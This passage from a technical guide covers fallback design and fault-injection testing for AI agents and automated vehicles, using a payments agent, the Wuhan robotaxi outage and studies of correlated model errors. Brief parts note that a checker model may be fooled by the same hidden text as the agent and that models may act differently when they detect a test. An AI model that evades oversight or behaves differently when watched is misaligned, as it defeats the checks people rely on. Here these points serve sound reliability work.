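| Today's exchange rate | Yesterday's rate, for reports only | Totals may be slightly wrong | "Estimated at yesterday's rate" |
| The usual model | One named second model, without the power to send payments | Explanations may be less accurate | The second model's name |
| Sending a payment | None | Nothing | "Payment 84 unconfirmed" |

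An empty entry, like the one for sending a payment, is as useful as a full one because it shows that no substitute is allowed. If the agent can't send a payment through the bank, it must not look for another way to move the money. The second model may fail along with the first if both run on the same provider's servers.

A substitute should start only when the original action can no longer take effect. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes a gateway that enforces this rule. The gateway fixes the choice of replacement tool before the first call runs, and blocks the switch while that call's outcome is uncertain. A quick lookup doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a check for a payment may find nothing while the request is still on its way (*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, 2026). In that case, sending the payment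 again is safe only with the original request's key.

Output from a substitute must carry a label wherever it appears. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) requires one on every reply from a model the user didn't choose. If the payments agent writes an estimated total into a spreadsheet, the word "estimated" belongs in the spreadsheet too, since the accountant may never see the chat. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the source the agent used, the route it took, the reason and the evidence that the action ran.

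Tests of substitutes need more than one score. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of error recovery, separately measures whether the agent corrected the error, left protected data alone, disclosed what had happened and completed the task. An agent that finishes every task with stale data and broad permissions would do well only on task completion.

The harness needs a limit on retries. Suppose half of all faults are permanent, and each retry has a 50% chance of clearing a temporary one. The first retry then works 25% of the time. After three failed retries, the chance that the fault is temporary has dropped to 0.0625 / (0.0625 + 0.5), or about 11%, so a fourth retry would work less than 6% of the time. Outages can last for minutes, so waiting longer between retries helps if the time budget allows.

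Without a limit, some agents keep making tool calls long after they have enough evidence to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) found that four coding models typically made 66 to 74 more calls after that point, while other models made 7 to 21. Retries can also multiply between layers of software. If the bank's software library, the harness and the model each make three attempts, the bank may receive 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore sets one limit on time and attempts for the whole failure, and forbids any layer from retrying what another has already retried.

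The limit should count attempts with substitutes as well as retries, or an agent could restart its count with every new tool. It should also leave enough time for an orderly exit. Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* documentation describes a working version for chat agents. When the recovery budget runs out, the software records an event and shows the user a message the developer wrote in advance. The payments agent's harness could do the same, then freeze the batch and send the finance director its handoff message.

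## Finding causes that disable the system and its fallback together

When the payments agent runs out of retries, the harness freezes the batch and messages the finance director. But if the agent failed because the company lost its internet connection, the message can't get out either. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables both the main system and its fallback.

A reviewer needs to know the chance that the fallback fails given that the main system has failed, but teams usually measure the chance that the fallback fails in a drill, while everything around it is working.

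### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers describe the difference with the beta-factor model, which they developed for nuclear power stations in the 1970s. Let b be the share of main-system failures whose cause also disables the fallback. In the remaining failures, the fallback fails for its own reasons with probability q. The chance that it fails when needed is then:

P(fallback fails | main system has failed) = b + (1 − b)q

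Suppose the main system fails 100 times a year, q is 1% and b is 5%. The formula gives 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about six unprotected failures a year, five of them from shared causes. A team that overlooks shared causes would expect only one.

Improving the fallback itself hardly changes this, because its failure rate can't fall below b. Cutting q to 0.1% still leaves 5.1 unprotected failures a year, whereas halving b leaves 3.5.

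Measuring b takes many failures. If the main system has failed 50 times and the fallback worked every time, the fallback's true failure rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence. Most teams therefore have to look for shared causes in the design.

The formula also doesn't account for how failures cluster. A fleet might average 100 unprotected failures a year because one car fails every few days, or because 100 cars fail on the same evening. The second pattern can overwhelm the people who have to rescue the passengers.

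### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese company Baidu, had a failure of the second kind. Its cars stopped in live traffic across Wuhan, and police began receiving reports at 8.57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) cites a video in which a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. The doors opened, but some passengers stayed inside because of the heavy traffic, and local media reported waits of nearly two hours. Police said nobody was injured, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the cars.

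Passengers' experiences with the help lines varied widely. One pressed the emergency button repeatedly and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Another used the button and reached a person in under 20 seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). A customer service representative contacted for City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* said they knew of no wider malfunction and asked for a vehicle number.

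The police attributed the outage to a suspected "system failure" and said the cause was under investigation. Apollo Go's customer service told local media about network abnormalities, according to EVMagz, but Baidu had made no official statement on the cause. The other explanations came from outside the investigation:

- A Tongji University professor quoted by Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, thought a broken link between the cars and the company's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software.
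- In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) stated as fact that 80 to 100 cars had lost their cloud connection and stopped where they were under a minimal-risk strategy. It named no source.
- Carscoops (2026) reported a claim from one unnamed source that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data. It put the number of cars at about 200.

On 2 April, a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. FintecDaily reported in September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, so the police's preliminary explanation appears to be the only official one. Service had returned to some districts by then. In November the company was still running road tests for a phased return, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

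Each explanation implies a different shared cause. If the cars lost their cloud connection, the same fault probably cut off the remote staff who could have helped to move them. Each car would have stopped as its fallback and then been stuck in traffic. If engineers ordered the stop, the connection was working, and the shared cause was a command that reached many cars at once, wherever they were.

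An operator can guard against both by having each car choose its stopping place with its own sensors and by sending any fleet-wide command to a few cars first. The help lines may have failed for a simpler reason, a surge of calls like the one during the San Francisco power cut.

China's industry ministry responded by ordering local authorities to review the safety of road tests, according to Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026). *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the government also suspended new permits nationwide. A mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechNode.

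According to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*, the version of the standard completed in June requires a car to rely on its own onboard systems when communications or remote assistance fail, for example by making a minimal risk stop. Under a literal reading, a stop in a traffic lane could satisfy this rule. The law firm Sidley noted in *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026) that an earlier draft used words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" without defining them. If the final text does the same, officials will have to decide whether stops like those in Wuhan are acceptable.

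### Stopping with some of the sensors missing

A self-driving car uses the same sensors to drive and to stop safely, so a sensor failure can also disable both. *Minimum Risk Maneuver Strategy for Automated Driving System Under Multiple Conditions* (Keio University, 2026) examines which stopping manoeuvres are still possible after such failures.

Researchers studying how an automated car stops began with a hazard and operability study, which applies guide words such as "no" and "part of" to each thing a system needs. They applied these words to the information the car needs about lane markings, the road shoulder and surrounding vehicles. This revealed dependencies that a list of sensors would not show. The car they modeled has one lidar, eight radars and four cameras, but only the two forward cameras can detect lane markings. If both fail, the car can't reliably keep its lane or change lanes,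 so it can only brake in a straight line. Low sun might blind both cameras at once.

The researchers then designed a strategy for choosing a manoeuvre. If the lidar and the radars covering an area have all failed, the software assumes that the area contains a vehicle. It assumes a stationary vehicle in front, where it last detected one or 200 metres ahead if the lane was clear, and a vehicle behind approaching at the speed limit. It estimates the time to collision with each real and assumed vehicle, then chooses among seven manoeuvres, from a straight stop to a lane change towards the shoulder.

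They simulated three motorway scenarios.

| Sensors lost | What the car did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar and front radars | Braked in its lane, easing off three times because of a car behind | Stopped 1.3 metres short of the assumed vehicle |
| Lidar and rear radars | Held its speed at first, then braked for the car ahead | Stopped without a collision |
| Lidar and left radars | Slowed, waited for a gap, then moved right twice | Stopped on the shoulder |

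The second scenario is the best evidence for the strategy because it includes a comparison. A car that only braked, at 4 metres per second squared, was hit from behind after 2.75 seconds. The result depends on the assumption that the driver behind responds to the car's external warning display within two seconds.

The trade-off is harder in the first scenario, where the car brakes for a vehicle that may not exist while a real one follows close behind. The researchers acknowledge that this could cause a rear-end collision if the following car were closer or faster, or its driver slower to react. The 1.3-metre margin may also be overstated, because the simulation treated the car as stopped once it slowed to 2 metres per second. If they measured the margin at that speed, braking gently to a full stop at 2 metres per second squared would use up another metre.

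In every scenario, the car has information on which sensors have failed, and its computer, brakes and steering still work. The sensors also fail completely, which is easier to detect than a delayed or degraded reading. The study therefore covers the loss of several sensors, but not an electrical fault that shuts down the radars and the driving computer together.

### When the driving computer loses power

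If the backup power supply fails after the main one, the driving computer has no power and can't choose any of the seven manoeuvres. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium says a failure mitigation strategy then has to stop the car in its path. Something other than the driving computer must apply the brakes.

One possible design uses a small brake controller with its own battery. The driving computer sends it a regular signal, and the controller brakes if the signal stops. The controller can't detect obstacles or look for a shoulder, but if the steering still has power, the car may be able to follow a path the computer stored shortly before failing.

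The consortium advises that a car capable of about 120 kilometres an hour should keep enough power for a controlled stop from that speed. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the car takes 8.3 seconds and 139 metres to stop. If the steering has failed too, a car braking in a straight line on a bend with a radius of 800 metres ends up about 12 metres to the side of its intended path, more than three lane widths. Backup power for the brakes alone is therefore enough only on a nearly straight road.

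Trying to reach the shoulder must not use up the charge the car needs to stop, so the designers should set a charge level at which it stops in its path instead.

Braking when a signal disappears makes sense if the signal travels within one car, but it is riskier if the signal travels over a mobile network, because one network fault can stop every car that relies on it.

### What an agent shares with its fallback

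An agent and its fallback often run on the same services. A reviewer of the payments agent should check at least these shared dependencies:

- **Model provider:** An outage, or a spending limit on the company's account, can stop the main model and any second model from the same provider.
- **Credentials:** If a login expires, the agent can't send payments and the harness can't cancel them or look them up. Separate logins help little if both expire on the same day.
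- **Network:** A lost connection cuts off the bank, and also the email and internet phone service that the harness uses to reach a person.
- **Context window:** This is the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Repeated error messages can fill it, and when the harness shortens the record to make room, it may remove the instructions on when to stop. A second model with a smaller window may be unable to accept the record at all.
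- **Checker:** A second copy of the same model may misread an ambiguous invoice in the same way. Hidden text that tricks the agent into paying a fraudster may trick the checker too.

An outage or an expired login usually produces an error that can trigger the fallback, but a lost instruction or a shared misreading may produce none, in which case the fallback never starts.

Moving the fallback into the harness means it no longer depends on the model or the context window, but it still needs a login and a network connection to cancel a payment. A daily payment limit enforced by the bank doesn't depend on any of these, or on the harness. The limit applies to correct and incorrect payments alike, but it caps the loss even if the company's own systems are all down.

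### How often different models make the same mistake

A checker from another developer may still repeat the system's mistakes, because different models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of benchmark results, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

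Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. Companies usually prefer these models, and choosing a fallback from another supplier may help least with them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend using a measure of model similarity that corrects for accuracy. The correction is necessary because two models that are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake. After the correction, the mistakes of more capable models were still more alike. Models used as judges also favoured answers from models similar to themselves.

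Shi and Assunção provide indirect evidence for agents. They found that a model is more likely to fail a software problem when other models fail it, though not necessarily with the same faulty code.

None of these figures is the value of b for a particular agent and checker. The 60%, for example, covers only questions that both models got wrong. Suppose a checker answers each question itself and approves the agent's answer if the two match. If the checker is also wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and gives the agent's wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it approves 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the agent's errors.

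A team can measure this share by collecting the agent's real errors and counting how many the checker approves. Invented errors are a poor substitute because they may be easier to catch than the errors both models make.

### What a test with random failures leaves out

A simulation that draws failures at random can hide their shared causes. The traffic-light system that Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) describe in *SIGMA* is an example. A language model turns written emergency instructions into priorities for movements through a junction, and a separate learned controller sets the lights. The controller can continue if the language model fails. The researchers simulated four junctions based on Kolkata traffic and reported that the system was robust to component failure.

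If a test of such a controller makes the language model fail at random and counts every fallback as successful, it sets both b and q to zero in the beta-factor model. The test can then measure how well traffic flows after a successful fallback, but not how often the fallback succeeds.

Timing the failures at random also hides how often they happen when they matter. Suppose emergencies take up 2% of the time and the language model is unavailable 10% of the time. If the two are unrelated, they coincide 0.2% of the time. But if storms cause both accidents and network faults, and the model is unavailable during half of all emergencies, they coincide 1% of the time. The model is still unavailable 10% of the time overall, and the average waiting time might barely change, but ambulances lose their priority five times as often.

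The test also leaves out failures that the controller doesn't detect. If the language model's reply is correctly formatted but gives priority to the wrong road, nothing triggers the fallback. A more realistic simulation starts with an event, such as a flood or a power cut, and works out everything it would disable, including the traffic detectors and the fallback.

### A dependency table

A reviewer can find many shared causes by listing what the main system and the fallback each need. The entries below are for one possible design of the payments agent, and a reviewer can replace them with another system's.

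| Dependency | Main system | Fallback | Shared? | What still works if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Provider A | None needed for the freeze | No | The whole fallback |
| Credentials | Payment login | Read-only login from the same identity service | Partly | Blocking new payments |
| Network | Office connection | Same connection | Yes | Blocking new payments, but no message gets out |
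| Context window | Record of the run | Stop rules stored in the harness | No | The stop rules |
| Checker | Model A prepares the payments | Model B, plus code that compares account numbers | Partly | The code comparison |
| Server and power | Office server | Same server | Yes | The bank's daily payment limit |
| Software updates | Weekly release | Same release | Yes | The bank's daily payment limit |
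| People | Finance team | Finance director or deputy | Partly | The frozen batch |

The reviewer should also ask what each supplier depends on. Providers A and B may rent servers from the same cloud company, and the director and the deputy may both be at the same conference. If nobody knows whether a dependency is shared, the reviewer should treat it as shared until someone finds out.

The team can then use its incident records to decide which row to fix first. Suppose the network causes three of the agent's 100 failures a year and the server causes two. Those rows alone put b at 5%, the value in the earlier example. Sending the harness's messages over a mobile data connection would remove the network failures from b and reduce the expected number of unprotected failures from about six a year to three. That estimate assumes the mobile connection is as reliable as the rest of the fallback,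 but an unused connection can develop a dormant fault, such as an expired SIM card.

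## Testing the fallback path

An expired SIM card in a backup phone connection causes no trouble until the main connection fails. Ordinary tests miss faults like this because they rarely trigger the fallback. Suppose the bank fails to confirm one payment in 1,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary payments will trigger the payments agent's fallback lookup about once on average, and has a 37% chance of never triggering it. Even if the lookup fails every time, the agent will complete about 99.9% of payments.

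*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) compared four versions of the software that carries out an agent's actions. Each version succeeded in all 1,000 of its ordinary trials. Xu then crashed the software just after an action had taken effect, or delivered the same request twice. The three simpler versions repeated the action in 117 of 200 such trials, while the fourth, which had a full set of safeguards, never did.

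Most agent benchmarks would not reveal this difference. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares itself with six other benchmarks. Five of them inject no faults, and the sixth does so only partly.

### Five steps of a fallback test

Fault injection means causing a failure on purpose to see how the system responds. For the payments agent, connected to a test account at the bank, one test could go like this:

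1. Inject the fault. Let the bank carry out payment 84, then discard its reply.
2. Confirm that the fault reached the system. The logs should show that the bank sent a reply and the harness never received it.
3. Confirm that the fallback ran. The harness should have blocked payment 85, looked up payment 84 and frozen the batch.
4. Check the outside world. The bank's own records should contain payment 84 exactly once, and the finance director should have the handoff message.
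5. Repeat the test while many other agents are using the same services, and then with a second fault, such as losing the internet connection just before the harness sends the message.

The team also needs a control run in which the test software sits between the agent and the bank but changes nothing. Iannillo and colleagues ran this control in their experiment with faulty tools and found no significant effect from the test software itself.

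Failing to check that each planned fault actually occurred can make an agent look more robust than it is. In the same experiment, 55 of the 450 runs meant to include a fault had none, in some cases because the agent answered without calling a tool. Excluding those runs increases the measured fall in the task-completion score from 60% to 67%. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that did occur were temporary or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about brief failures.

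Xu could not prove that the bank-style "lost reply" fault had occurred in 500 trials on each of two operating systems. Xu counted those trials as unknown and ran a new set in which the test software recorded a receipt for each fault. Marking each injected fault in the run's log, as the tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) does, can also provide this proof.

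The third step matters because a good outcome can have another cause. In Xu's new trials, the simpler versions had no protection against repeats, and they repeated every alert and every ticket update. Changes to a case's status were never repeated, but only because the case system rejected the second change once the case had left the required starting state. A team that tested only status changes would have wrongly concluded that the agent's software prevented repeats.

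For the fourth step, Xu recorded what happened in the outside system separately from the agent software's own record. In one comparison, Xu switched off reconciliation, the step in which the software checks the outside system to find out whether an action took effect. After 100 crashes, this version had repeated no actions, but it could not determine in any trial whether the action had taken effect. A team that counted only duplicate payments would give this version a perfect score, even though someone would have to investigate all 100 payments.

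Safeguards take time, so a fallback that works in a single test may build up a queue when many agents need it. Xu's full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. A second fault can also affect the safeguards. When Xu stopped the full version from saving its evidence, 75 of 100 actions remained unresolved, because the software will not mark an action as complete without that evidence.

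Ten kinds of fault make 45 pairs, and the two faults in each pair can occur in either order and at different moments. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports that a tool called FATE explores such combinations in ordinary software. A team without such a tool can start by testing the pairs that its dependency table links to a shared cause.

### Forced failures in a tax agent

In *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, Santos (2026) injected faults into agents that work out value-added tax. For each of 40 invented sales, the agent had to classify the goods or services, choose the country whose rules applied, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the customer, rather than the supplier, had to account for the tax. A rule-based program supplied the correct answers.

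Santos built five versions, all with Claude Haiku 4.5. One was a single agent working alone. In the other four, a coordinating program divided the five subtasks among one, two, three or five workers, checked each result and allowed retries. Each version attempted each of the 40 cases five times without a fault and five times under each of three fault conditions, for a total of 3,000 runs with faults.

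- **Forced timeout:** The model call responsible for one chosen subtask failed to return.
- **Tool outage:** The rate lookup returned an error on the first call and then worked.
- **False output:** The test software replaced the result of one subtask with a wrong result in the correct format, supported by a plausible but wrong rule.

The table shows the share of final answers that were correct.

| Version | No fault | Forced timeout | Tool outage | False output |
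|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75.5% | 73.5% | 78.0% | 56.0% |
| One worker | 72.0% | 88.0% | 70.5% | 40.5% |
| Two workers | 83.0% | 81.0% | 84.0% | 34.5% |
| Three workers | 83.0% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 34.5% |
| Five workers | 77.0% | 77.5% | 81.0% | 31.0% |

Retries dealt with most of the timeouts. Accuracy barely changed in four versions but rose by 16 percentage points in the one-worker version, which processed nearly three times as much text as usual. Santos attributes the rise to the extra attempts at the whole task, which the coordinating program filtered through its checks. If that is right, the one-worker version might do just as well on ordinary cases with the same extra attempts.

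The 3,000 runs provide limited evidence on outages. The outage affected only eight of the 40 cases, so 800 of the runs had no fault. If it had cut accuracy on those eight cases by 25 points, the figure in the table would have fallen by only five points, which is within the margin of error. At least 39 of the 40 affected runs of each version ended with an answer that passed the checks. But the lookup always worked on the second call, so the test covered a brief interruption, not a long outage.

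False outputs made every version worse. The two- and three-worker versions were the most accurate on ordinary cases but lost the most, 48.5 points each. A team that chose a version by its accuracy on ordinary cases would have picked one of these two.

The format checks could not catch the false result because Santos had designed it to pass them. The four versions with workers still replaced it in about 78% of runs, but they gave the right final answer in at most 40.5%. Sometimes a later worker had already used the false result, and sometimes the replacement was wrong too. Tests therefore need to check the final answer, even when the log shows that a repair ran.

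The single agent's loss was smaller, but it can't be fairly compared with the losses of the versions with workers, because the test software altered the single agent's result only after the agent had finished its whole answer. Comparisons among the versions with workers don't have this problem. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar gap between kinds of fault. Five agent configurations passed 92% of tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of tests in which a tool returned bad data.

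### The timeout runs that Santos discarded

The timeout results in the table come from a second attempt, because every run in the first one failed. The test software was supposed to deliver the task to a worker and then lose the model's reply, but it skipped the delivery. When the worker retried, it started from an empty conversation and had no task to complete.

If Santos had published those runs, readers would have concluded that no version could survive a timeout. After the defect was corrected, between 96.5% and 100% of runs produced an answer that passed the checks. An injected fault has to leave the system in the same state as a real fault would, and the easiest way to check this is to read a few complete run records before counting any results. Getting the same result in every run is a good reason to read the records again. Before the second attempt, Santos also wrote down a prediction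 that all five versions would cope, which made it harder to explain away a surprise.

The corrected test still differs from a real timeout because the software reported the timeout immediately instead of waiting for the 120-second limit. The results therefore show whether the agents recover, but not whether they recover in time. A team whose agents must meet a deadline should run at least some of its tests with the full delay.

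Santos found two other defects, one of which was a bad fallback. A comparison needed a tuned prompt, but somebody had skipped the tuning, and the test software silently used the ordinary prompt instead. Santos changed the software to stop with an error when the tuned prompt is missing, then reran the comparison.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a fallback fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

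(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n. Observing no failures in 300 trials therefore supports a failure rate below about 1%, and observing none in 3,000 supports a rate below about 0.1%.

The halt test needed about 370 clean runs for the same 1% bound because that figure uses a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and so replaces the 3 with 3.7. A single failure also raises the 3 to about 4.7, so 300 trials with one failure support a bound of only about 1.6%.

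The rule assumes that the trials are independent, and repeats of one scenario are not. Suppose a team runs 30 scenarios ten times each without a failure. If the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, the nine extra runs of each add nothing. The team has 30 trials, not 300, and the bound is about 10%. When repeats are only partly alike, statisticians use an effective number of trials:

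effective trials = total runs / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of repeats per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ρ = 0.5, the 300 runs count as 300 / 5.5, or about 55, independent runs, and the bound is about 5.5%. A team that has seen no failures can't estimate ρ from its own results, so the cautious choice is to count scenarios rather than runs.

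Xu's study shows how much it can matter whether trials are independent. In 100 trials with lost or delayed replies, the simplest version repeated the action 66 times and the full version never did. If the trials were independent, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be less than one in a billion billion. But the trials came from only 12 cases. Eight cases favoured the full version and four were ties, which gives a probability of about 0.8%, or roughly 10% after correcting for 13 comparisons. Xu offers this calculation by case only as an illustration, but it is a much better guide to how the two versions would compare on new cases.

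Santos handled this problem by averaging the five repeats of each case before comparing versions, and estimates that confirming the main differences would take about 90 cases. Repeating the same 40 cases more times would not replace the need for new ones.

### Track tests and BMW's framework

A car maker cannot easily stage 3,000 independent failures on a test track. The published outline of ISO 23793-1 lists two kinds of test for a minimal risk manoeuvre. The basic function test covers the manoeuvre itself, and the takeover test covers a person taking control during it. Each has a procedure and a confirmation step. The standard also sets conditions for the weather, test course and vehicle, and rules for developing test cases. The exact procedures and pass criteria are in the full text, which ISO sells.

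The outline has no separate test for holding the car at a standstill or resuming operation, although the standard has requirements for both. The standard also leaves out fault detection, so passing these tests is evidence only that the car can perform the manoeuvre.

BMW combined track tests with other evidence for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. For software faults, it relies on engineering measures, such as automatic code analysis and tests that run every line and branch, because there is no broadly accepted way to measure software reliability statistically. Random hardware faults have known rates, so engineers can calculate their combined effect. To assess performance limits, such as a sensor that sometimes misses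 a stationary vehicle, the method uses statistics from experiments and customers' cars.

In a simplified example, a car has three sensors and brakes if at least two detect an obstacle. In 1,000 trials, the first sensor never misses the obstacle, the second misses it once and the third misses it twice. The framework estimates each sensor's failure probability as (failures + 1) / (trials + 2), which gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. These are average estimates, so they are lower than the 3/n bound. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the obstacle is about 0.0011%. Testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 trials without a failure to reach the same estimate.

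This hundredfold saving requires the sensors to fail independently. If a shared cause blinds two sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the car's failure rate is about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that 1,000 trials will include no such case. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and lidar may both miss stationary objects, and they use experiments and expert knowledge to model causes of failure that sensors share.

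Their example of a failed fallback has the same structure. A car loses control of its steering and tries to brake to a stop, but on a slippery road the braking is also impaired, and the car may hit something. A team that tests this stop only on dry tarmac will overestimate how well it works.

To test the software, BMW's engineers can insert errors and failures into a simulation at their estimated rates. They can also compare a sample of the simulated results with the behaviour of a real car. After release, under the framework, a team reviews every minimal risk manoeuvre in the fleet around the clock and shuts the system down on stretches of road where these manoeuvres cluster unexpectedly.

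For a reviewer of fallbacks, the main weakness is that the worked example of a partly blocked lane leaves component failures and extreme weather out of the risk calculation. It assumes that the car detects these conditions and then hands over to the driver or performs a minimal risk manoeuvre. It therefore assumes that the fallback is reliable, which needs separate evidence. Werling and colleagues also simplified the numbers to explain the method, so the numbers do not measure how safe BMW's car is.

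### Dormant faults and the time between tests

A fallback can pass 3,000 trials in one week and still fail the following month because its SIM card has expired. A dormant fault like this stays hidden until somebody tests the fallback or needs it, so it can go unnoticed for no longer than the time between tests.

Suppose faults occur at a rate f and the team tests the fallback at intervals of t. When ft is small, the chance of a fault during one interval is about ft. The fault is equally likely to occur at any point in the interval, so on average it lasts for t/2 before the next test reveals it. The expected time without a working fallback is therefore ft × t/2 in each interval of length t, and dividing by t gives:

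share of time unavailable ≈ ft/2

With one fault every 1,000 days on average and a test every 90 days, the fallback is unavailable 90 / 2,000 = 4.5% of the time. Weekly tests would reduce this to 0.35%. If each repair takes five days, the fallback is unavailable for another 0.5% of the time.

The formula also holds only if the test reveals every fault. If the quarterly test reveals only 80% of them, and the rest stay hidden until a full test once a year, the share is 0.8 × 4.5% + 0.2 × 18.25%, or about 7.3%. A test that sends the finance director a message but never checks that it arrives could miss faults in this way.

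Scheduled tests are a poor way to catch faults caused by changes to the system, so the team should retest an agent's fallback after any change to its model, prompt, tools or permissions. A new model may continue past a warning that stopped the old one, and a new prompt may make the agent ask for confirmation it already has. A tool update may reword the error message that triggers the fallback. An administrator may remove a permission that seems unused but that the harness needs to look up payments.

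After such a change, the earlier clean trials no longer count towards n unless the team can show that it doesn't affect the fallback. Repeating all 300 trials for every small prompt edit may be too expensive, so a team could run a short set of critical faults after each change and the full set before releasing a new model. It should also run the short set regularly when nothing appears to have changed because, as Xu notes, a provider's name for a model does not prove which internal revision is running.

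### Live drills and simulation

A live drill injects a fault into the system doing the real work. The practice, known as chaos engineering, grew out of a set of tools at Netflix called the Simian Army, according to ReliabilityBench. Its main advantage is that it tests the real logins, phone numbers, queues and staff, which a simulation has to imitate. The expired SIM card, for example, would show up only in a test of the real connection.

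Live drills are useful for finding dormant faults, but there are too few of them to show that failures are rare. If a team runs four drills in a year and all succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still about 53%. Drills can also do harm. A drill with real invoices could pay a supplier twice, and a practice stop on a motorway would endanger the cars behind.

Simulation can run thousands of trials, including rare combinations of faults, without harming anyone. But it covers only the faults its builders thought of, and its version of the bank may behave better than the real one. Even a fairly realistic injected fault can differ from a real failure. Xu actually terminated the running software, but points out that this is not equivalent to a power cut.

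It makes sense to simulate most faults and use live drills to check the simulation's assumptions. Once a month, the payments agent could send £1 between two of the company's own accounts while the test software discards the bank's reply. The team would then compare the result with the simulation and measure how long the finance director takes to respond. It should hold some drills at busy times and without warning the director, who would answer faster if expecting a message.

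Each drill needs a limited scope and a way to stop it. Iannillo and colleagues' software labels the faults it injects so that people reading the logs can tell them from real ones. The harness should hide these labels from the agent, because models may behave differently when their input indicates a test. When the drill ends, somebody has to confirm that the test software has stopped discarding replies.

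## Judging whether the fallback has been assured

After months of clean tests and drills, a team may tell a reviewer that its payments agent "fails safely". The reviewer can't check that claim without knowing which failures it covers, what state the agent reaches and how the team knows. An assurance case provides this information in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

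Engineers who work on driverless vehicles call this a safety case. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) says the argument should be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". It has to explain which claim each test result supports, so a folder of 3,000 results isn't enough by itself. The best-known standard for safety cases, UL 4600 from the standards body UL (2023), lists the topics that a case for an autonomous vehicle has to address but doesn't prescribe a layout. A team that wants a layout can start from the argument patterns in the University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments*.

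### Turning one claim into five

For the payments agent, the main claim could be: "When the agent can't safely continue a batch, it freezes the batch before a wrong payment becomes irreversible, and an authorised person resolves it." Each of the five stages then becomes a smaller claim that a reviewer can check.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The harness detects missing and wrong replies from the bank | Injected faults, and a check of finished batches against the bank's records | The bank's records are correct |
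| Decide | The harness freezes the batch when it should, and rarely otherwise | A pilot with the trigger on and off | The pilot's invoices resemble today's |
| Act in time | The freeze takes effect within 20 seconds | Timings from the conditions that call for a freeze | The bank accepts cancellations for 60 seconds |
| Hold | No program pays an invoice from a frozen batch | The bank's records from a drill that lasts a whole weekend | No other program has the payment login |
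| Resume or close | Only unpaid invoices go out, under their original keys | The bank's records after trial restarts | The bank stores the keys for longer than the freeze lasts |

The assumptions need as much attention as the evidence. If the bank shortens its cancellation period to 15 seconds, the timings in the team's log will still be correct, but the freeze may come too late. Each assumption therefore needs a named person who would hear about such a change.

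UL Standards & Engagement, which publishes UL 4600, expects similar detail from companies with driverless trucks. Their safety cases should explain how the fallback responds, what timing the companies assume, which test, simulation or field evidence supports the response, and what risk remains.

### How a case can rest on a fallback nobody has examined

Engineers often keep a safety case manageable by excluding difficult conditions from the operational design domain (ODD). *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* points out that this works only if the car has ways to remain inside its ODD, such as a minimal risk condition. The fallback therefore has to deal with the conditions the engineers exclude.

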